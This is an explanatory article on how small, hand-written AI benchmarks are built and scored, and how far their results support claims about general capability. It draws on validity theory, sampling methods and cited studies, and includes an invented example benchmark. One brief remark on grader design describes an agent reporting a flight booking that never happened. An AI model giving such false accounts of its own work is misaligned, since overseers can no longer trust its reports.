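# What Small Authored Benchmarks Can Show About General AI Capability, and How to State Their Limits

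## What a small authored benchmark is

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Evaluators give the same tasks to several AI systems and compare the scores. Benchmarks for early language models consisted mostly of single questions with short answers. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are language models that work through a job in many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. One such task may take a skilled person a whole working day, and a benchmark may contain fewer than fifty of them.

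Evaluators usually write these tasks themselves or adapt them from existing material. The tasks are "authored" in that they are not a random sample of the work that programmers, analysts or researchers do. Their results still matter outside the laboratory. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, notes that many AI developers have committed to using measurements of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. At OpenAI, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) proposed *MLE-bench*, a test of machine-learning engineering, as one such measurement for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

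### The parts of a benchmark

Evaluators' terms vary, but the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, fit most current practice. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The agent works on it in an environment, which consists of the files, programs and data it can access. A harness connects the model to that environment by supplying instructions, tools and memory, and by passing on the model's commands. (Anthropic calls this the agent harness, and uses "evaluation harness" for the software that launches the tests and collects the results.) A run, which Anthropic calls a trial, is one attempt at one task. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded, and the score summarises those decisions over all the tasks.

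A grader may check what the agent wrote during its run or the state of the environment afterwards. The two checks can give different results, because an agent can end its run by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no booking.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and several universities, includes a task that illustrates these parts. The task uses a program that turns scanned documents into tables. The program should find the grid of each table, assign each piece of recognised text to its cell, and write the result to files in three formats, but it was deliberately broken for the task. The only specification the agent sees is a written instruction to repair it.

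The environment is a container, a sealed copy of an operating system that starts in the same state every time, with the broken program and its data inside. A harness named Terminus-2 opens a terminal session in the container. The model repeatedly sends a command and reads the output, for an average of 239 rounds per run in this benchmark. It can test its repair against some public checks, but these cover only file formats, command-line behaviour and a few simple examples, and they add little to the score. The run ends when the model stops or after 90 minutes.

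Then the grader starts, inside the same container. It generates harder inputs that the agent has never seen, with variations such as renamed fields, missing values and rotated or cropped images. The authors have divided each task into K subtasks, and the grader gives each subtask k a mark r_k between 0 and 1. The reward for the run is the weighted average

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K),

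where the weights w are equal unless the authors chose to count the final goal more heavily. If R reaches 0.95, the run goes down as a pass. With five equal subtasks, four perfect marks and a 0.7 give 0.94, which is a failure. This is not a contrived case: the model Kimi K2.6 reached exactly 0.94 on another of the tasks and passed none of the 46.

The benchmark has 46 tasks, so passing the document task adds 2.2 percentage points to a model's score. Grok 4.5 had the highest score of the 17 models that Li and colleagues tested. It passed 13 tasks, or 28.3%.

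Changing any of the parts can change that number even when the model stays the same, so a percentage can't be attributed to a model without these details. When Li and colleagues raised the required reward from 0.95 to 1.0, the score of GPT-5.5 fell from 15.2% to 10.9%. The harness can matter even more. MLE-bench counts how often an agent's result would have earned a medal in a past data-science competition. Chan and colleagues got 8.7% from GPT-4o with a harness built for such competitions, but 4.4% and 0.8% with two others. The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% when only one of eight attempts had to succeed.

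### Why demanding benchmarks are small

Kwa and colleagues count seven tasks of eight hours each in RE-Bench, a test of research engineering in machine learning. MLE-bench has 75 competitions. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has 46 tasks, in nine categories of three to seven tasks according to its task list. (One passage of the paper gives 21 categories instead, which would mean about two tasks in each.) Benchmarks can be much larger when the tasks already exist. SWE-Lancer, for instance, collects 1,400 paid jobs from a freelance marketplace. When evaluators have to build long tasks themselves, the cost soon becomes prohibitive.

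The work of building a small authored benchmark starts with writing the tasks. Each repair task in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench needs a broken project, a weak baseline program, a full solution and a set of hidden checks that give the full solution a perfect reward. Li and colleagues wrote 120 candidate tasks and kept 46. They also ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the tasks repeatedly and adjusted the design until the tasks were hard but still solvable, so a low pass rate on the finished set partly reflects how hard they chose to make it.

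Adapting existing material takes almost as much work. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. They excluded competitions organised by the site's users, which Kaggle vets less strictly for quality, and this left 586. The team went through these by hand, and at least two machine-learning engineers screened each of the 75 in the final set. They then wrote grading code for each one and built a new test set wherever Kaggle had never released the test data.

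To compare machines with people, an evaluator needs people to do the tasks too. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and a failed attempt gives no completion time. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

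Running the tasks also takes time and money. MLE-bench allows 24 hours for each of its 75 competitions, so a full pass can take up to 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, and Chan and colleagues repeated most of their experiments three times. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the average run lasts 89 minutes and costs $10.80. Running one model once through all 46 tasks therefore takes about 68 hours of running time and costs roughly $500, and doubling the number of tasks would double both.

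A small benchmark can still be a good one. Anthropic recommends that developers of a new agent begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to a product tend to have effects large enough to detect with so few tasks. That advice is for teams checking whether their own agent has improved at its job. The same few dozen tasks would have to meet a much higher standard to support a claim about what AI systems can do in general.

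### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability the evaluator set out to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers needed it for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Evaluators can't directly observe "reasoning" in a language model either, so they infer it from the number of correct answers.

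Anthropic describes a flaw found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a well-known collection of command-line tasks. One task told the agent to write a script but not where to save it, and the tests looked for the file in one particular place. An agent could write a faultless script and still fail, so the result depended partly on guessing the file path. Scores can also be too high. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning, and models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, take this as a likely sign that models had seen the original problems in training, in which case part of the score reflects memory.

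External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other tasks, settings and conditions. A test can measure an ability well on its own tasks and still predict performance elsewhere poorly. Kwa and colleagues checked for this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks that take people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. A success rate from the less messy tasks would overstate how well the same models do in messier conditions, which are common in paid work. Chan and colleagues concede that MLE-bench has a similar limit. Its competitions come with a clear problem statement, clean data and a fixed measure of success, whereas real AI research includes working these out.

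The messiness study also found that models improved over time at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks. The trend therefore carried over from one group to the other, even though the level of performance did not. Whether a benchmark is externally valid thus depends on the claim it is used to support.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In November 2025, Bean and colleagues, a large group led from Oxford, published the most systematic study of how often benchmark makers attend to such matters. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to remove off-topic papers, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers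 read these and kept 445.

One reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each paper: what ability the benchmark was supposed to measure, where the tasks came from, how they were scored and what the paper claimed. A second reviewer independently did the same for 46 randomly chosen papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is only moderate agreement, so the results are less precise than their decimals suggest.

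| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| At least some handcrafted task items | 43.3% |
| Random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Handcrafting was the most common source of tasks, so authored items are normal practice and not peculiar to agent tests. The figure for validity is generous because it includes authors who offered any evidence at all, even those who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs had.

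The neglect of statistics is the most troubling of these results for anyone with a small benchmark. In a short summary of the review, Bean and colleagues warn that many cases where one AI system appears to beat another could be due to chance. A few lucky answers hardly change a score based on thousands of questions, but a single lucky pass on one of RE-Bench's seven tasks would raise a plain pass rate by about 14 percentage points.

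It is less clear how far the figures apply to today's agent benchmarks. The corpus ends with the 2024 proceedings and excludes tests that companies published without peer review. More than 80% of its benchmarks relied at least partly on exact-match scoring, which suggests that most were closer to exams than to jobs lasting hours. Statistical practice also varies among agent benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues give confidence intervals, and Chan and colleagues give standard errors over repeated runs, while the main results of Li and colleagues rest on one run per model and task. The review also found that better sampling can give a small dataset more construct validity than a larger one, so adding tasks is not always the remedy.

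### Four general conclusions

A reader of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench could draw four broad conclusions from its 46 tasks. Seven tasks fall under software and reverse engineering, and a model that passed most of them might seem competent at software engineering as a whole, including work that no automatic check covers, such as agreeing with other people on what to build. Another six tasks involve scans, medical images, satellite pictures and similar material. A model that passed these might seem to have multimodal grounding, the ability to connect words with what an image or a screen shows, but in most of them the agent repairs a program that processes the images and could conceivably do so without looking at one.

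Because the tasks span nine fields, readers may conclude that a system which does well in all nine would transfer that ability to a tenth. Because the agents work for up to an hour and a half without help, success may also look like evidence of autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for days or weeks. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated much further, projecting from 170 tasks that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that now take a person a month, provided that the results generalise to real work.

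## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

All four conclusions go beyond the score that prompts them, and some wordings go much further than others. We can compare the wordings using an invented benchmark of 20 authored tasks in four task families. A task family is a group of tasks made from the same recipe, so their results tend to rise and fall together. An imaginary agent attempts each task once, always with the same harness.

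| Task family (invented example) | What the agent has to do | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | Repair a fault in an existing program | 5 of 5 |
| Charts and screenshots | Answer a question by reading a picture | 4 of 5 |
| Office tools | Change something in a spreadsheet, calendar or mailbox | 5 of 5 |
| Multi-hour builds | Write a program that would take a skilled person several hours | 3 of 5 |

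The agent passes 17 of the 20 tasks, or 85%. A cautious evaluator would report that number and describe the tasks. A bolder one might write that the agent can do software engineering, or that it has a general ability to solve problems at a computer.

### Six levels of claim

Several claims fall between the cautious report and the bold one. The table below lists them from narrow to broad. Each depends on its own assumption and on the assumptions above it.

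| Claim about the agent | Extra assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It did 17 of these tasks once | The grader judged correctly, and the agent did not find the answers ready-made | Full records of the runs and a check of the grader's decisions |
| It does them repeatably | The recorded runs were typical | Several runs of each task under the same conditions |
| Its accuracy on this set is about 85% | The average includes every task and every run | Results for all runs, with reasons for any that the evaluator left out |
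| Its accuracy on similar tasks is about 85% | The 20 tasks are typical of a wider set | A description of that set, and results on new tasks from it |
| It is competent in a field, such as software engineering | The wider set covers the field, and agents that pass such tasks also do the real work well | A map of the field's tasks, and results from actual work |
| It has a general ability to solve problems | One ability explains the results and would also show in fields that nobody tested | Agreement with other measures of the ability, and correct predictions about new fields |

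Repeatability can take many runs to establish. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing it 29 times in a row. An evaluator therefore needs about 30 straight passes to claim, with the usual 95% confidence, that the agent fails the task less than 10% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n. At the prices Li and colleagues report, 30 runs of all 46 tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench would cost about $15,000. Finding out which tasks are unreliable takes fewer runs. If an agent passes a task half the time, five runs will include both passes and failures 94% of the time.

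Repeated runs also show whether an agent's failures are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across all of them. An agent that always passes 17 of the 20 tasks and always fails the other three has an accuracy of 85%. An agent that passes each task 85% of the time has the same accuracy on average, and a single run of each task isn't enough to distinguish the two. Someone who knows which tasks the first agent fails can avoid giving it those tasks, but the second agent might fail at any task.

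NIST, the US standards agency, calls performance on exactly the tasks in a benchmark "benchmark accuracy", and expected performance on the wider set of similar tasks "generalized accuracy". It is hard to decide which tasks count as similar. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) proposes grouping test items by the conditions and operations they involve, whichever benchmark they come from, and defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour across such a group. By that standard, the families in the invented benchmark might be the wrong way to group its items. For example, a screenshot task in which the agent copies figures into a spreadsheet could have more in common with the office tasks than with a question about a bar chart.

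A claim about a whole field needs more than a good sample of similar tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the automated testing of agents, cites a finding by Meimandi and colleagues that agent evaluations systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them. The problem is which aspects of performance the evaluations measure, so a more representative set of tasks would not fix it.

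*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes among the loose everyday idea of something ("the background concept"), an explicit definition of it ("the systematized concept"), the measuring instrument and the individual measurements. It argues that machine-learning researchers appear to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument. In the invented benchmark, "office work" is the loose idea and the five office tasks are the instrument. Unless the evaluator writes down whether office work includes phoning a supplier or calming an angry customer, nobody can judge how much of it the tasks leave out.

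### Criterion or construct

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) offers a procedure for working out which evidence a claim needs. The first step is to identify whether the claim is about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly (such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook), or a construct, which an evaluator can only infer (such as mathematical reasoning). The next step is to ask whether the claim concerns the property the evaluator measured. If it concerns a different one, the evaluator has to say whether the measurement supports the claim directly or only through a construct.

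When a claim is about exactly what the evaluator measured, Salaudeen and colleagues ask mainly for content validity, which means that the test covers the relevant material, and for external validity if the claim is to hold in other settings. When the claim is about a different criterion, they also ask for criterion validity, which is evidence that the measurement predicts that criterion. This can work without any theory. If scores on one test reliably predict scores on another, people can use the first test to predict the second even if they disagree about what the first one measures.

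A claim about a construct takes the most work because the evaluator also has to show that the parts of the test reflect the parts of the ability (structural validity), that the score agrees with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity), and that the score does not simply reflect something else, such as memorisation (discriminant validity).

Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school pupils. Suppose an AI system solves 15 of 20 Olympiad problems. This result is a measurement, and the 75% accuracy is a criterion. One person concludes that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it can reason about mathematics as well as a human expert.

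The textbook claim is about a different criterion from the one measured, but Salaudeen and colleagues consider the inference reasonable because Olympiad problems often involve advanced techniques, including linear algebra. This is a little generous, because the organisers choose problems that pupils can solve without university mathematics, and a textbook may ask for routine calculations in an unfamiliar notation. An evaluator can easily check the claim by giving the system the textbook questions, or by testing many systems on both sets to see whether those that do better on one also do better on the other.

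The evaluator could also support the same claim indirectly, by arguing that Olympiad success shows mathematical reasoning and that mathematical reasoning leads to success with the textbook. This would require evidence that the Olympiad score reflects reasoning rather than, for example, familiarity with old contest problems, and that the textbook questions call for the same kind of reasoning. When the evaluator can test the claim directly, the indirect argument adds risk without any benefit.

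Another exam can't establish the claim about human-expert reasoning. Human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Salaudeen and colleagues argue that Olympiad results are weak evidence of any of these. They would want the score to agree with, for instance, experts' own assessments of a system's reasoning. They would also want what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, an account of how abilities relate to each other and to things people can observe. Psychologists have such networks for human intelligence tests, in which separate tasks serve as indicators of working memory or of reasoning about new problems. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation still lacks an explicit one.

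The words "human expert" add a second comparison, which requires measuring the experts too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. If an evaluator compares a system's actual answers with those of an ideal mathematician, the system may fall short of a standard that real mathematicians don't meet either.

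Companies make similar leaps when they label their results. Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce a table in which Anthropic, announcing a model in 2024, listed the GPQA benchmark under graduate-level reasoning and SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, under agentic coding. GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is reasonable evidence that a system can answer such questions, partly because specialists wrote them and do much better on them than other people do. Whether the system could answer scientific questions in general is less certain, as the original GPQA paper has no evidence that the score predicts later performance elsewhere. The paper also doesn't compare the score with other tests of reasoning. (Salaudeen and colleagues deliberately considered only the evidence in that paper, so later studies could fill some of these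 gaps.)

The same distinctions apply to the invented benchmark. "The agent passes most office tasks built to this recipe" concerns the criterion that the evaluator measured, and the evaluator could test this claim on new tasks built to the recipe. "The agent would save an accounts department time" concerns a different criterion, which the evaluator could measure by timing the department's work with and without the agent. "The agent understands office work" concerns a construct, and five passes are a very small part of the evidence this claim needs.

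The procedure shows what kind of evidence is missing, but not how much would be enough. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of the GPQA claims subjective, and they advise requiring stronger evidence when a mistake could do more harm. A claim about reasoning would need stronger support if a hospital planned to rely on it for triage than if a company wanted to sell a puzzle game.

### Why success and failure differ as evidence

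The agent's three passed builds disprove the claim that it can't build any program of this size. That claim means the agent would fail under every condition, so one valid success is enough to disprove it. The two failed builds show only that the agent did not succeed under the conditions of those runs, not that it can't build those two programs.

However, the success has to be valid. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a program that picks every word at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any given answer, but that doesn't mean it can do mathematics. They also imagine telling a language model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asking it for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't added the numbers.

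Their definition rules out such cases. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume models have intentions. A model counts as trying to add when addition is the best explanation of its output, and an evaluator can check this by changing the question. The output should change if 24 replaces 23, but not if the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that was told to output 57 fails the check because it would still answer 57 when 24 replaces 23.

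Luck is a smaller worry with long tasks than with short questions, because an agent is very unlikely to write a working program by typing commands at random. But it could have seen the solution in training or found a copy online, and then a pass would be no evidence that it can build such a program from scratch.

Failures need a different kind of scrutiny. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) draws on the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. One of his examples is that babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, which might suggest they don't know that unsupported objects fall. But babies have poor control of their hands, so researchers designed a test that didn't depend on it. Babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float in mid-air than at objects resting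 on a surface. Firestone interprets this to mean that they knew about gravity all along.

An AI model may fail a task it could otherwise do because of a badly written instruction, a missing tool, a short time limit or an unsuitable harness. For example, GPT-4o's medal rate on MLE-bench varied widely with the harness. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a task can mask what a model is capable of. The effort to remove such obstacles is called elicitation, and a failure after poor elicitation is weak evidence of inability.

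Evaluators still can't explain away every failure. Firestone also describes Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people and taught American Sign Language. They chose signs because a chimpanzee's throat might be unsuited to speech. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing removed the most obvious obstacle, his failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than a failure to speak would have been.

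Firestone describes a similar case among machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, an older kind of image-recognition system, to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine performed at or near chance, although they easily learned to judge whether two shapes were touching. The networks had only two answers available, as people did, and blurred vision did not explain the result. The finding is good evidence about those networks, but not about the very different models that companies sell today.

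When an agent fails, an evaluator can also look for the step that went wrong. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that process both text and images, compares three success rates for the same task:

- natural capability, the rate without any help
- intrinsic capability, the rate when the model receives correct answers to the steps that come before the task
- resilience capability, the rate when it receives false answers to those steps

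To find out why the invented agent failed the chart task, the evaluator could run the task again several times with the correct figures from the chart typed into the instructions. If the agent now usually passed, it had probably misread the chart. If it still failed, it had probably misused the figures. Supplying false figures would show whether the agent accepts them or checks them against the chart.

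Repeated failure also puts an upper limit on an agent's plausible success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how models learn to reason, applies the 3/n rule to a task that a model failed in all 128 attempts. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is below about 3/128, or 2.3%. A rate that low is negligible for an office assistant but may matter for a dangerous task, since someone who could make a thousand attempts might still succeed about 20 times at a rate of 2%. Harding and Sharadin make a related point that a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, may be cause for concern even if the model shows it in only one situation.

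Harding and Sharadin recommend testing a model for a capability on many examples under several sets of conditions. The evaluator discards outputs that were not attempts at the task, then checks whether the model succeeds reliably on the rest under at least one set of conditions. Discarding outputs is risky because an evaluator who wanted a good result could dismiss every failure as not a real attempt, so Harding and Sharadin want the evaluator to decide in advance what counts as one. They also advise caution when few attempts remain, which could easily happen in a family of five tasks.

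The asymmetry reverses for claims about what an agent always does. One valid failure refutes the claim "The agent always completes office tasks in our standard setup", even if better elicitation would have produced a success, because the setup is part of the claim. A company deciding whether to use an agent usually cares about claims of this kind. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could help an attacker has more reason to ask what it can do with the best available prompts and tools.

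### The dispute over "general" benchmarks

Some researchers doubt that any benchmark could support the broadest claims. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) take the title of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum said to contain everything. Its rooms hold odd collections, such as things found on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think benchmarks of "general" ability are presented in much the same way, although any dataset is finite, specific and made in a particular context.

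They examine ImageNet and GLUE. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the standard test of visual recognition. Its creators took most of the categories from a dictionary-like database that linguists had built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. To build GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", its creators informally surveyed colleagues, collected about 30 suggestions, and narrowed them down partly for practical reasons such as licensing. GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE contain only English, yet in 2021 Microsoft described a model's above-human score on SuperGLUE as "an important milestone toward general AI".

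Better sampling could fix some of this. A new ImageNet could, for example, include more photographs from China. But Raji and colleagues also object in principle that no dataset can embody a general ability, so they reject simply expanding the dataset as a solution. They accept that GLUE can show whether a model generalises across its tasks. They want the field to reserve benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and to study broader abilities by other means, such as analysing errors, testing for particular weaknesses, or removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

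The usual reply is that scientists routinely draw limited conclusions from imperfect tests. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test may fall short as a measure of reasoning and still support a narrower claim. They quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They also cite evidence that new training methods that improve results on several benchmarks tend to improve results on new tasks too. A finite benchmark can therefore provide some information about tasks it doesn't include.

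Salaudeen and colleagues cite Raji and colleagues with approval on the damage that overgeneralised results do, and neither group would accept the invented agent's 85% as proof of general ability. They differ over whether better evidence could ever justify a claim of general ability. Raji and colleagues' argument is persuasive against someone who treats a score as the measure of a general ability, but much less so against someone who uses the score as one piece of evidence and says which other pieces are missing.

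Claiming too little is also a mistake. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collected cases in which researchers made language models look weaker than they were. In one, Jia and Liang (2017) added distracting sentences to a reading test and fooled the best systems of the time. Later authors cited the result as a fact about current systems, but on one version of that test the score had risen from 39 for the best 2017 system to 69 for a 2019 system, which halved the errors. Bowman also sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed the weaknesses of language models, and found that the models they studied were typically almost three years old.

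Bowman gives two reasons to worry about this. People who use a system every day and find that it works will stop listening to researchers who insist it doesn't, even when those researchers warn of real harms. And a society that underestimates its current systems will be less prepared for more capable ones. Bowman doesn't defend hype, and he grants that Raji and colleagues show why better benchmarks alone are unlikely to be enough.

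He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately proposes no such rule for successes, because developers usually try to preserve successes and eliminate failures in the next generation of models. An evaluator who followed this rule for the two failed builds would have to disclose, for example, that the five build tasks were chosen because an earlier version of the agent struggled with them. The 3 out of 5 success rate would then be a poor guide to how often the agent completes multi-hour builds in general.

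## Describing which tasks the benchmark represents

The agent's 85% on the invented benchmark is informative about other tasks only if the evaluator has described which ones the 20 tasks represent. That description starts with the target population, which is the wider set of tasks the evaluator wants to make a claim about. "Computer work" is too vague, because people could disagree about whether a given job counts. "Everything the 40 employees of a small software firm do at a computer in an ordinary month" is much better, because the firm could in principle list it all. The list would include jobs few benchmark authors think of, such as chasing an unpaid invoice.

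Next, the evaluator lists the features that vary across these jobs and picks the ones most likely to affect an agent's success. Three plausible choices are the kind of work, the time it takes a skilled person, and whether the instructions are complete. Each combination of values is a cell in a grid, and the evaluator counts the tasks in each cell.

### A coverage grid

| Kind of work (invented example) | Complete instructions, under 15 min | Complete, 15 min to 2 h | Complete, over 2 h | Incomplete instructions, under 15 min | Incomplete, 15 min to 2 h | Incomplete, over 2 h |
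|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing programs | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading charts and screenshots | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Using office tools | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing new programs | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grid has 24 cells, and the 20 tasks fall into six of them. No task has incomplete instructions, which leaves half the grid empty. The agent's weakest result was 3 out of 5 on the multi-hour builds, but the tasks that take more than two hours are the same ones that require a new program, so the evaluator can't tell whether the agent has trouble with long tasks or with writing programs from scratch. Adding a few long repair jobs and a few short new programs would help to settle this.

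Extra features soon make the grid unmanageable. If the evaluator also recorded whether the documents are in English, whether the agent may ask questions, and whether it can undo a mistake, the grid would have 192 cells, and 20 tasks could fill at most about a tenth of them. An evaluator therefore has to limit the number of features and decide which empty cells matter. A cell with 1% of the firm's work can probably stay empty, but if an empty cell contains a third of the work, the claim has to exclude that work.

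The mix of work also changes the average. If 60% of the firm's jobs were new programs, 20% were office tasks and 10% were each of the other two kinds, the agent's expected pass rate would be 74%. If 70% were office tasks and 10% were each of the other three kinds, it would be 94%. Reweighting cannot fill an empty cell, because there is no result to weight.

The evaluator should also record who wrote the tasks, what material they used, and what they discarded. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) does this for GSM1k, a set of new problems modelled on GSM8K. Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems, each working from three GSM8K examples and without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved every problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded those on which the two answers differed, which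 left 1,419. A quality audit left 1,375, and the team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's. Because the paper reports these counts, readers can see that the second solve removed a third of the problems, and suspect that it removed confusing or difficult ones more often than easy ones.

### Four ways of choosing tasks

Bean and colleagues distinguish four sampling methods, and each supports a different inference.

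| Method | How the evaluator picks tasks | What the score can support |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Takes what is easy to get, such as an existing exam | A statement about those tasks; anything wider depends on why somebody else chose them |
| Criterion | Takes tasks from a larger set according to stated rules | A statement about tasks that satisfy the rules, if the evaluator used all of them or a fair sample |
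| Targeted | Defines a space of tasks and deliberately picks from different parts of it | A comparison between the parts, but an overall rate only if the evaluator knows how common each part is |
| Random | Defines a space of tasks and draws from it by chance | An estimate of the average over that space, with a margin of error |

One example of a convenience sample is AIME, an American mathematics contest. Because the contest bans calculators, its organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict its performance on similar problems with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

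Random sampling is the only one of the four that justifies an overall average without further assumptions, but it requires a list of all the tasks an author might write, and nobody has one. The software firm could approximate this by drawing jobs at random from its records and turning each into a test task. It would have to count the jobs it couldn't convert, since these are unlikely to resemble the rest. If there are no records, the evaluator can at least draw cells of the grid at random and write tasks for those, which stops authors from writing only the tasks that come to mind first.

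Spreading tasks over a grid can also work better than picking them at random. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) tried to predict an agent's score on a full benchmark from a fraction of its tasks. One of their methods sorts tasks into categories by features such as type, field and length, then takes one task from each category in turn. With a fifth of the tasks, it had the lowest typical error of any method on five of ten agent benchmarks. For GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, running 100 tasks cost $47 instead of $225 for all 500, and the estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points. However, the population in this study was the benchmark itself, so a subset that accurately reproduces the score on the 500 repairs still leaves out whatever those 500 leave out.

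### Measuring coverage by tool sequences

Describing tasks by kind of work and length gives little information about what an agent does during them. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage by the order in which the agent has to use its tools. The paper uses τ²-Bench, where an agent handles customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telecom company while another model plays the customer. Changing a booking might require the agent to look up the customer, search for flights and then update the reservation. Benchmark authors usually write the customer's story first and work out the tools afterwards, so many stories need much the same sequence. The paper's proposed method, TASTE, starts from the tool sequences.

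It first generates candidates one tool at a time. The probability of the next tool t depends on the two tools before it, c:

P(t | c) ∝ (S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λ)^T

S⁺ is how often t follows c in sequences that a language model judged plausible, and S⁻ is how often it does so in sequences judged implausible. Both include a small correction so that no frequency is zero. λ sets the weight of the implausible cases, and T decays during training. With λ and T both equal to 1, a tool with frequencies of 20% and 5% would be eight times as likely to come next as one with 30% and 60%. Sequences that change a reservation after cancelling it, for example, soon become rare. After 3,000 rounds of generating and judging, 86.7% of the sequences were plausible, compared with 6.7% when the method picked tools uniformly at random.

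The second stage groups 2,000 candidate sequences by similarity and takes the most central one from each group. The grouping treats a search for direct flights as much closer to a search for one-stop flights than to a cancellation. In the third stage, a language model writes a customer story and database records to fit each sequence. Another agent then has to solve the task, given an incomplete, shuffled list of the right steps. Finally, a model makes the task harder, for instance by making the customer vague or adding a fully booked flight on the right route.

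The 278 new tasks cost $725 to generate. The average difference between tool sequences rose by up to 124%, and the share of distinct short runs of tools by up to 111%. Scores mostly fell. When GPT-5.2 played the customer, Gemini-3-Flash went from 82% to 56% on airline tasks, from 87% to 55% in the shop and from 94% to 61% in telecom. (The abstract reports a fall to 0.28, but that figure matches a stricter measure based on three attempts per task.)

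Keren and colleagues suggest that the old scores reflected a saturated benchmark more than robust ability. Their results make this hard to establish, because they widened the coverage and hardened the tasks at the same time. In a separate comparison, hardening alone cut success rates by 36% to 55%. Both changes together cut Gemini-3-Flash's success rates on airline and shop tasks by a similar amount, 50% to 53%, when it also played the customer. Broader coverage may therefore have contributed little to the drop. The tasks also don't follow the frequencies of real customer requests, so a common sequence and a rare one can count equally towards the score.

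### How authors' choices move the score

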